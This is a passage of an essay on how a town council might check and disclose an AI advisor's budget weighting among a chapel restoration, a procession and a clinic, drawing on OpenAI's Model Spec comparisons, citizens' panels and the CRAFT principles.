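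A council could check an advisor's weighting with a method OpenAI used to compare its principles with public opinion. OpenAI had people rank four possible answers to a prompt, and had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The council could ask residents to rank four memos about the chapel, each with a different weighting, and then see which one the advisor's own memo most resembles. The rankings would need to come from real people rather than simulated ones.

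### The case against correcting

Correcting an advisor's weighting could favour whoever lobbies best. A national museum can commission a survey of its non-use value, and an orchestra may have staff who write its funding bids. The people who run a procession probably have neither. If a council requires a figure for non-use value, the museum will have one ready, and the extra funding for culture may go to the organisations that need it least.

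Choosing residents by lot is a partial defence. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate randomly selected citizens' panels by how they frame an issue, and that Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such panels permanent. However, the lottery usually draws from people who have already agreed to take part, so residents with no free evenings may be missing. An arts organisation that sends a good speaker as a witness could also still sway the panel.

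A more serious objection is that finishing the restoration in the example above would take £550,000 from the clinic. The patients who lose their appointments may be poorer than the people who admire the painting. Willingness to pay rises with income, so adding survey values could further favour richer people. If the advisor gave the chapel little because the patients were seriously ill, raising the chapel's share would replace a defensible judgement with a worse one.

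This is a good reason not to aim for any particular share. A council can correct a missing line, a mismatch between words and numbers, or a visitor forecast that drops when the clinic would benefit, and then accept whatever share results. Some of these corrections may favour the clinic. If the chapel's share is still low, the remaining question is how much urgent need should count, and councillors should answer it themselves.

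Every remedy that relies on wording also gives more influence to the officer who writes the prompt, and few councillors will read it. Because objectivity is only a default in OpenAI's models, an officer who dislikes religious events could openly tell the model to give them no weight. Maginative reports that OpenAI forbids developers to present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, but the company is unlikely to notice one sentence in a town's budget request.

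Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer five principles for policymakers that help with this: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. They are advice, and Fourie and colleagues present no test of whether following them improves decisions. Applied to the town, they would mean the following:

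- **Control:** The council decides what to use the model for and keeps staff who could prepare the budget without it.
- **Rigour:** Someone checks the visitor forecast and the clinic's patient numbers against the original sources.
- **Accountability:** A named officer answers for the weighting and cannot blame the model, much as Judge McMahon would not let the government blame ChatGPT.
- **Fairness:** Staff ask whom or what the model has probably under-represented and look for evidence elsewhere, for example by talking to the families who organise the procession.
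- **Transparency:** The council discloses how it used the model, in more detail when the model has shaped the substance of a decision than when it has only tidied the prose.

Dividing a budget is a matter of substance, so full disclosure should include the prompt, the named weightings and any versions the officer tried and rejected. The rejected versions matter most, because an officer who can run a prompt twenty times can pick the answer they prefer. If the council publishes this before the vote, the procession's organisers can check what the officer told the model about them in time to object.
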